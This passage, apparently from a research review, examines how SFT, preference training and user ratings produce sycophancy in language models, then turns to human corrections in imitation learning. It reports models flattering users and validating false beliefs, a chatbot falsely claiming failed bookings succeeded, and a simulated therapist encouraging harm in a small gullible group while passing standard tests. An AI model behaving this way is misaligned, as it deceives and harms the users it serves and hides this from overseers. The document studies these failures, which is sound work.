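| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
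| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT version scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained version. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points, and three of those four rows are for OLMo 3. It lowered the score in four others. Across all nine rows, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points.

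OLMo 3's opinion score rose most, by 11.7 points, in the last stage of training, which came after preference training and used RL with verifiable rewards. These rewards come from an automatic check, such as a unit test, without a human judge. The cause of the rise is unclear, and the same kind of training added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3.

SFT had the biggest effect on the social test. On open-ended requests for advice, OLMo 3 validated the user's feelings in 47 percent of its coherent answers before SFT and 84 percent after. People who answered the same questions validated the user's feelings 19 percent of the time.

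However, the 92 percent figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training. Tülu 3's opinion score rose from 84.8 after SFT to 92.0 in the later version. Measured from the neutral point of 50, the SFT version had only 83 percent of the later version's bias. SmolLM3 already sided with the user 91.8 percent of the time after SFT, so it had little room to rise.

The social scores also hide larger changes in both directions. Yang and colleagues took one set of prompts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of OLMo 3's answers that validated these people from 74.0 to 87.6 percent, and the share that avoided direct guidance from 65.8 to 83.9 percent. But it lowered the share that accepted their version of events from 87.7 to 70.5 percent. The overall social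 score includes only the first of these changes.

Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to particular training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how far training examples lay along it. On average, SFT and preference examples lay similarly far along the direction, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In every model family, the four datasets furthest along the direction were SFT datasets.

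This part of the evidence is weaker. For OLMo 3, the highest-ranked dataset consists of arithmetic word problems, which aren't sycophantic, so the direction probably also reflects tone or subject matter. Pushing a model strongly along the direction also made it choose "Agree" even when the user's stated view called for "Disagree".

The number of examples is not a good measure of influence either, because preference training teaches the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers lay further along the direction than the rejected ones.

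### Preference data without human raters

Yang and colleagues suggest that human preferences may be less responsible for sycophancy than developers' choices about training data. But the preference data for the three models they studied contained few human judgements, if any. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how OLMo 3's developers made its 260,000 preference pairs. In 125,000 of them, the preferred answer always came from one model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and the other 10,000 were synthetic conversations. A GPT model also judged the pairs for Tülu 3. SmolLM3 used the Tülu 3 pairs and a second set built with the same two Qwen models.

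The results from these models are therefore evidence about preference training as a method, but they provide little evidence about human raters. They also fit the covariance theorem, under which training can raise or lower agreement depending on the reward. Mixed results across nine comparisons are unsurprising if rewards favour agreement on a minority of prompts, as in the three reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested. The results do contradict the stronger claim that most sycophancy comes from preference training, at least in models of this size.

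Preference training can still have a large effect without any human bias. Blank and colleagues tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, and objected to each answer in 11 ways, for example by telling the model to acknowledge its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after preference training.

The pairs of Qwen answers caused most of this. Qwen3-32B gave in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. OLMo 3 gave in 35 percent of the time when Blank and colleagues trained it only on those pairs, and 0.6 percent of the time when they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred. They repeated the training with 15 pairs of teacher models, and the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76 percent of the variation in how often the trained models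 gave in.

The data contained no explicit examples of the behaviour. Only 4 percent of the conversations had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 conversations. In those, the user usually had a fair point, and both the preferred and the rejected answer accepted it. This limits the claim that only comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers matter. The claim holds for a reward fitted separately to each prompt with unlimited data, but a real network generalises from other prompts, so a developer could remove every biased comparison of that kind and still train a more sycophantic model.

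The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged also raised the rate, but by less than half as much. Blank and colleagues suggest that larger models write better answers and are also more sycophantic, so a judge that picks the better answer tends to pick the one from the more sycophantic model. The tendency to mention AI spread from Hahm and colleagues' model in much the same way. Human raters could also favor answers from more sycophantic models for this reason, even if they don't prefer agreement.

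OLMo 3's preference data came from models, and training on it still made OLMo 3 give in more often. This also weakens the case for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models, a remedy that Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports.

Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on their own factual test of the same OLMo 3 versions, probably because their objections were harder to resist. Each included a specific wrong answer, and some added a false claim of expertise or an invented source. OLMo 3 already gave in to 60.5 percent of these objections after SFT. But both papers found a rise in OLMo 3 and a fall in Tülu 3.

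Human preferences may also have influenced these models indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the SFT text came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training. If human raters made those models sycophantic, the smaller models could have learned to imitate them during SFT. Blank and colleagues' results make this plausible, although SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the rise that preference training did.

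As a first check on human judgements, Yang and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies that people had written and voted on. The more popular reply lay further along the sycophancy direction in about 52 percent of pairs, and the average difference was a quarter to a half of that in the models' own preference data. This suggests that people slightly prefer agreement, but Reddit voters are not annotators, and the measure is doubtful for the reasons already given.

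None of these researchers trained two copies of one SFT model on the same pairs of answers, one with human labels and the other with labels based on correctness. There is good evidence that human raters sometimes reward agreement with a false belief, but without such a test there is no good estimate of how much sycophancy this adds to a finished chatbot.

### What the tests count as sycophancy

Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for several behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of models from five families and found two behaviours with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent before post-training (SFT and everything after it) and present in every version afterwards.

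A suggestion in a question can sway a model even before the model is trained on human preference data. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found this effect in OLMo 2 within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. Annotators cannot have caused the effect at that stage, though they could still strengthen it later.

Yao and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with the result of Yang and colleagues' factual test, in which pretrained models gave in more often than any later version. The prompts may explain the difference. Pretrained models only continue a text, so Yang and colleagues gave them a transcript that ended with the user's objection and the words "Revised Answer:". Such a transcript is likely to continue with a changed answer even if the model has no tendency to please people. This makes it hard to interpret why models gave in less often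 after SFT than after pretraining, but the comparison between SFT and preference training does not have this problem.

Similar-looking answers can have different causes inside a model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the right kind 57.8 percent of the time, but the model's activations separated the three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. A stage of training could weaken one kind and strengthen another while a single overall sycophancy score stayed the same.

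Agreement is not always a fault. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose calling an answer sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have signalled a belief, preference or self-image; the answer must shift towards it; and the shift must make the answer less sound, for example by leaving a false premise unchallenged. Sympathy alone does not qualify, nor does changing an answer in response to good evidence.

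By this rule, the social test is the hardest to defend, because it counts validation as sycophancy even when the answer misleads no one. The factual test fits the rule best, because the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. On that test, preference training made two of the three model families less sycophantic.

The usual account also claims that people like sycophantic answers enough to reward them. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found no study that measured how people perceive it. Researchers cannot distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness by asking a model "Are you sure?", and a test in which users describe themselves may confuse sycophancy with ordinary personalisation. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", when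 nobody has asked people what they think of the answers.

The criticism also applies to Yang and colleagues, because they used language models as judges in all three of their tests. It applies in part even to Sharma and colleagues, who analysed choices people made but used GPT-4 to decide which answers matched the user's views.

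## What changes when users supply the ratings?

Most of the preference data described so far came from paid annotators or from other models. Companies also collect ratings from their chatbots' users, at almost no cost. Unlike most annotators, users are judging answers to their own questions and want something from them. They also lack the written guidelines annotators usually work from, and they often rate an answer before finding out whether it was any good.

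A model can also adapt to individual users in ways it cannot adapt to most annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. Training can therefore reinforce only what works on annotators on average. A user's messages reveal their opinions, moods and circumstances, so training can reinforce different behaviour towards different people.

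### Rating the answer to your own question

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. Someone who writes a misconception into a question usually holds it, while a stranger who rates the answers may not.

Suppose one person in ten holds a misconception. Those who hold it choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 90 percent of the time, and everyone else does so 20 percent of the time. Randomly chosen annotators would then pick the agreeing answer in 27 percent of comparisons (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2), so the correction would lead by about 1.0 in reward. If the raters were instead the people who asked the question, all of whom hold the misconception, the agreeing answer would win 90 percent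 of comparisons and lead by 2.2.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. A direct test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and a group of strangers label the same pairs of answers. Existing data are hard to use for this, partly because users and annotators are not always separate groups. The annotators who produced HH-RLHF, for example, held the conversations themselves. But they were paid to chat, so they may not have believed the misconceptions in their own prompts.

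### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' reactions and tested the result on the public. Users can attach a heart emoji to a message from Meta AI, and they do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a message would get one. Messages without a heart counted as negative examples, although most users who left no heart had probably expressed no opinion.

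They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. In a live test with randomly assigned users, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
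| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When hearts were weighted most heavily, the model sometimes said goodbye in turn after turn while the user was still continuing the conversation.

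This is an added failure by the strict test, because the versions differed only in how much user feedback counted. The reward model predicted hearts well, and across ten earlier models its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Users did leave more hearts, but hearts mostly reflect a warm tone, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The 28 percent rise amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million messages, so the reactions of a small minority changed the answers that everyone received.

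### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

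A small change in weights can reverse which answer the total reward favors. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 1 point higher than an agreeing answer, while the thumbs ratings score the agreeing answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs ratings make up 30 percent of the total reward, the correction still scores 0.1 higher (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2). At 40 percent, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy would cut the odds of agreement to about a third in the first case and multiply them by about seven in the second.

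User feedback probably added the failure, but this has not been established. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a version of the update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

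The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. Higher thumbs ratings could mean that the answers had become either more useful or more flattering.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

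OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over problems with deception or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. That could help if the volunteers look for faults, but if they only report whether they like the model, their feedback would have the same weakness as the A/B test.

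### Why people give flattery good ratings

The users who liked the update may not have been careless. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), people preferred sycophantic advice even though it made them less willing to repair a relationship.

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The researchers also chose 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these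 cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with the sycophantic version, on scales from 1 to 7.

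| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the advice | Willingness to return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and often described it as objective or fair. A friendly tone did not change the effect on their judgement. Labelling the reply as written by an AI did not change the effect either, although people gave the same reply a lower rating when they thought an AI had written it.

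These results partly address the complaint by Batzner and colleagues that nobody had measured how people perceive sycophancy. But the experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much participants liked the endorsement and how much they disliked the criticism. Cheng and colleagues also didn't train a model on the ratings, so their results show an incentive for sycophancy but not how much of it training would produce.

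The incentive is still a serious problem for anyone who treats ratings as evidence of safety. In these experiments, people gave higher ratings to the version that left them more certain and less willing to apologise, which makes the ratings misleading about harm, not just uninformative. A reward model trained on such ratings would score agreement higher, and collecting more of them would not help.

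As in the simulated shop, an answer can mislead the person who rates it, and the most thoroughly misled users may never complain. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of this in real conversations with Claude. They looked for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they sampled carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, a moderate or severe risk of distortion was associated with a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. In about 50 cases, users had apparently adopted false beliefs that Claude had validated, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret.

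This evidence is observational, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who do not. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so negative ratings can still help a developer find faults. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that an answer was safe.

### Finding the users who are easy to please

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues studied this by training a small, safety-trained Llama model on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each answer from their point of view. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both.

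In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but its booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them.

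Williams and colleagues accepted that most real people would not reward a therapist for this, so they repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of susceptible users. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even if the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

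The RLHF objective helps explain why the other 98 percent gave so little protection. Suppose susceptible users reward harmful encouragement 1 point more than good advice, and everyone else rewards it 1 point less. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes the groups, encouragement averages 0.96 points less than good advice, so training discourages it. If the prompt reveals the group, the ideal policy depends only on how that group rates answers. The share of susceptible users then affects how much data there is to learn from, but not which behaviour earns the most reward.

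This also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the test prompts did not resemble messages from susceptible users. Adding ordinary safety data during training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the data.

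The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and tried to talk users out of it instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the filter didn't remove these conversations. In the therapy setting the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, and a post with the same title as the paper reports that it eventually removed almost all of the conversations. The chatbot still became harmful, apparently because users rated the slightly worse answers higher among those that passed the filter, and the model generalised from them to much worse ones.

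The simulation shows that a model can learn through training to identify a vulnerable minority of users if one exists and its ratings reward harm. It doesn't show how many real users rate answers this way or how clearly their messages would identify them. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic, because users who took up a harmful habit always had a good experience. Unlike Meta's model, theirs also had no competing reward for accuracy or safety. Williams and colleagues cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but its training code has turned out to have serious problems.

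Studying real users this way would be expensive, and letting a chatbot encourage them to take drugs would be unethical. A developer could instead check whether a model's answers to the same question change depending on what it has learned about the user. This check is more important for chatbots that remember past conversations. OpenAI says memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence of a general effect.

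### The lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits rely on consumer protection law (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

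These are allegations, and neither article reports a court finding. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for younger users and continues to add safeguards. In its accounts of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI conceded that one version was sycophantic and that user ratings probably contributed, but did not say that it wanted this behaviour or that the behaviour caused the injuries described in the suits. The cases may not settle what caused the sycophancy, since a state might win by proving that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, without showing which part of the training was responsible.

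## Why can human corrections make a learner worse?

People give corrections while the system is still acting, whereas they usually rate an output after it is finished. A correction can therefore show the system how to recover from its own mistakes. Demonstrations seldom show this, which is why, when a policy copies them, its small errors compound. But corrections are hard to give well. The person may have to name the right action without performing it, react within a second, or push a robot arm that moves in several ways at once. The learner then trains on what the person did, even if they meant to do something else.

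### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

The standard method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in rounds:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and a policy learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The policy acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken there.
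3. The new labels join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole set.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

The proof that this limits compounding error replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. Let the policy control the first t steps of a task and the expert the rest. Giving the policy one more step raises the expected cost only if it chooses a different action from the expert. Call the average probability of that ε, measured in the situations the policy itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then finishes the task. Over T steps,

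cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + u × T × ε

Plain copying measures ε only in the situations the expert reaches, and its guarantee limits the extra cost to T²ε. For a 100-step task with ε = 0.001, that limit is 10. The bound above gives 0.2 if one wrong action can add at most 2 to the cost. After enough rounds, DAgger comes within a constant of that bound, provided some policy can match the expert's labels with an error of at most ε across all the situations in the data.

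The guarantee depends on u, which is small if the expert can recover from a mistake in a few steps. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and a track that floats in space. More demonstrations did not help a policy that only copied the expert, since the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

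### Naming an action without performing it

The guarantee is about matching the expert's labels, so it is only as good as those labels. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested how well people provide them. Ten Berkeley students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then added to them to train two policies. For one, the student gave 40 more demonstrations. For the other, the robot made 40 attempts, and the student watched each on video at half speed and used a mouse to mark how the arm should have moved.

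The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and those trained partly on corrections succeeded about 40 percent of the time. Here, adding human corrections produced a worse learner than adding the same number of demonstrations.

To see whether the labels were at fault, Laskey and colleagues had five of the students drive the arm and then try to reproduce their own movements with the mouse. The students had trouble labelling even movements they had just made. The correlation between the original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for the arm's rotation and only 0.22 for its extension, where 1 would be a perfect match.

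Bad labels may explain only part of the gap. The robot's own attempts took it into awkward positions, some of which required backing up or sharply changing direction, movements which are harder for a policy to learn. The corrected policies predicted held-out labels less accurately, with an average extension error of 3.4 millimetres compared with 2.1, but either bad labels or harder movements could cause this.

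Simulations suggest that random mistakes alone would not do lasting damage. When Laskey and colleagues randomly replaced each label with probability 0.3, DAgger and plain copying both still reached the expert's level with a flexible policy, though they needed more data. The students gave far less data than that, and their errors may have been biased in one direction.

DAgger can also settle on a worse policy when every label is correct. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a robot that has to choose left or right three times but can learn only "always left" or "always right". The expert goes left each time, but a quarter of the time the robot slips to the right on the first move, after which right is correct for the other two. "Always left" is the better policy, averaging 0.5 wrong moves per run compared with 1 for "always right". But if the robot learns "always right" from unlucky early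 demonstrations, every later run adds one label for left and two for right, so most labels favour right however long training continues. The chance of learning "always right" at the start is one in four after a single demonstration and one in 64 after five. A policy that could choose differently in different places would avoid this problem, so the result mainly concerns simple learners.

### Taking the controls

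A natural remedy is to let the person act. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out that people control a machine partly by noticing how it responds. Under DAgger, their input may have no effect, or control may switch at random between them and the policy, which makes the steering seem delayed. Pilots who sense that they have only partial control tend to overcorrect.

In HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control, and the policy trains only on the person's actions during these takeovers. Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Over about the same amount of test driving, the car left the road six times and hit one simulated car after plain copying, left the road once and hit one car after DAgger, and did neither after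 HG-DAgger. They warn that this was too little driving for firm conclusions. In simulation, where they could test more, HG-DAgger also learned faster, and DAgger became unstable in later rounds as the policy got more control. They suspect that the apparent delay had made the driver's labels worse, but they did not test this directly.

Takeovers introduce a different bias, because the data now depend on when people choose to step in. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes a model of that choice. If the person has one action in mind, the probability that they intervene is

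Φ(value of their action − value of what they expect the robot to do − c)

Here c is the drawback of intervening, such as the effort of grabbing the controls, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. When c is 1, a person intervenes 84 percent of the time if their action would be better by 2, and 31 percent of the time if it would be better by only 0.5.

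Small errors are therefore underrepresented in takeover data, and so are errors that nobody foresees, because the formula uses what the person expects the robot to do, and someone who trusts the robot too much will not intervene. Bıyık also uses the absence of a takeover as evidence that the robot was doing acceptably. That is reasonable if the person is watching and able to act, but if they have looked away, the robot learns that its mistake was acceptable. Kelly and colleagues say their method does not suit tasks in which people cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

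The timing of takeovers can also help identify risky situations. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks together, recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over, and used the later takeovers to set a warning threshold for disagreement. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it.

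### A push that changes too much

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm, but because the arm has many joints, a person who pushes it one way often moves it in another way as well. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem.

The robot gives each path a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as the arm's height above the table and the tilt of the cup it is carrying. After a push, it compares the corrected path with the planned one and changes the weights:

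new weight = old weight − α × change in the feature

The learning rate α sets the size of the update. Suppose a robot ignores height (weight 0) but keeps the cup level (weight 1). Someone pushes the arm down, which lowers the height feature by 0.8 but accidentally raises the tilt feature by 0.3. With α at 1, the weight on height rises to 0.8, as the person wanted, but the weight on tilt falls to 0.7, so the robot now puts less priority on keeping the cup level. The person then has to correct the tilt, and that push may disturb the height.

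The remedy is to assume that a person means to change only one feature at a time. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), the robot works out which feature the person most probably meant to change and updates only that weight. In the example, the weight on tilt would stay at 1. Someone who wants to change two features at once has to correct them one after the other, though the second correction can come a moment later.

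Bajcsy and colleagues compared the two rules in a user study. People taught the robot better when it updated one feature at a time, especially if the task required changing more than one feature. The result is good evidence of an added failure, because both rules learned from people's pushes and the worse one learned more from the accidental part of those pushes. However, the method needs a list of features in advance, which a large neural network that works from camera images doesn't have.

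### Praise as a message

A person can also correct a learner with praise and blame. Reinforcement learning can use these as the reward, but people do not usually mean them that way. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give the example of an owner who wants a dog to follow a path to the house and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. The dog will learn the route if it takes the biscuit to mean "that was correct", but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will walk back and forth along the path and never go in.

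A small calculation shows how easily this happens. A learner starts three steps from its goal. It gets +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away, and it values a reward one step later at 95 percent of the same reward now. Walking straight there earns

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² = 2.85

One step forward and one step back earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. Repeating this forever earns

0.525 / (1 − 0.95²) = 5.38

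Pacing back and forth is worth almost twice as much as finishing. The learner can do even better by walking to the last position before the goal and pacing there.

| Behaviour | Total if a step away costs 0.5 | Total if a step away costs 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk straight to the goal | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Pace at the start forever | 5.38 | 1.49 |
| Pace just before the goal forever | 6.12 | 2.41 |

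The teacher can break the loop by penalizing each step away by at least 0.85. But a penalty that seems proportionate for one step in the wrong direction may well be smaller. The boat race had the same fault, but here a person creates the faulty reward one step at a time.

Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people give feedback of this kind in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Feedback ranged from −1, a mild electric shock, to +1, a few treats. The researchers added up each person's feedback along a six-step loop that left the path, crossed the garden and returned to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of 1.20. Nearly half the participants rewarded dogs just for being on the path, even when the dogs were walking away from the house.

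When asked whether a dog would prefer to receive two scoldings followed by four praises or to receive nothing, 92 percent of the participants chose the scoldings and praises. They seem to have known that the loop would be attractive, but they still used praise to comment on each step.

In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog gradually learned the route, then walked the loop on the last day. The average total reward for the loop was still positive, at 0.67, but fewer people (24 of 37) rewarded it overall, partly because they had begun to praise correct steps less. The dog followed a script, so none of them saw it start to exploit their praise. But in later experiments, Ho and colleagues had people teach real learning algorithms and again found a strong bias towards using rewards as messages.

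In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found that people teaching a simulated robot used rewards to guide its next action as well as to judge its last one, and gave more positive than negative feedback. An ordinary RL algorithm would treat a reward meant to encourage the next action as a reward for the last one.

### Praise that depends on progress

A learner can avoid the loop by ignoring future rewards and choosing whichever action people are likely to praise most, as an algorithm called TAMER does. But TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs, and people's standards change as the learner improves.

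MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed this with another virtual dog. They told participants that the dog was already bad, alright or good at reaching a goal without crossing green squares. In its first two runs, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good.

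An algorithm that treats these scores as a fixed property of the step may learn that an improvement was a mistake. It can also lose something it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects appeared, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. This was much less than it had received for staying still before, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving forward, and the robot drove forward.

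Their alternative, COACH, treats feedback as a judgement of how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. The technical name for this is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected total if the policy also chooses the first action. If the three routes are worth 0, 6 and 10, the middle one has an advantage of 6 for a dog that normally takes the worst route and −4 for a dog that normally takes the best. The same step can therefore deserve praise early in training and blame later. Any praise makes the action more likely, so weak praise cannot undo strong praise. Pacing was worthwhile because the learner added up the praise it could collect in future, which COACH does not do.

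COACH taught the robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER taught it three of them. But the trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked. Ordinary people's feedback also matches the advantage (how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour) only roughly. The advantage should be zero when a dog that usually takes the middle route takes it again, but participants gave that case their lowest average score.

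Timing adds another error. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they want to comment on, and the robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made another 6 to 24 decisions by the time a reward arrived. COACH assigns each reward to the decision the robot made about 0.2 seconds earlier and gives some of the credit to earlier decisions.

### Scores that drift

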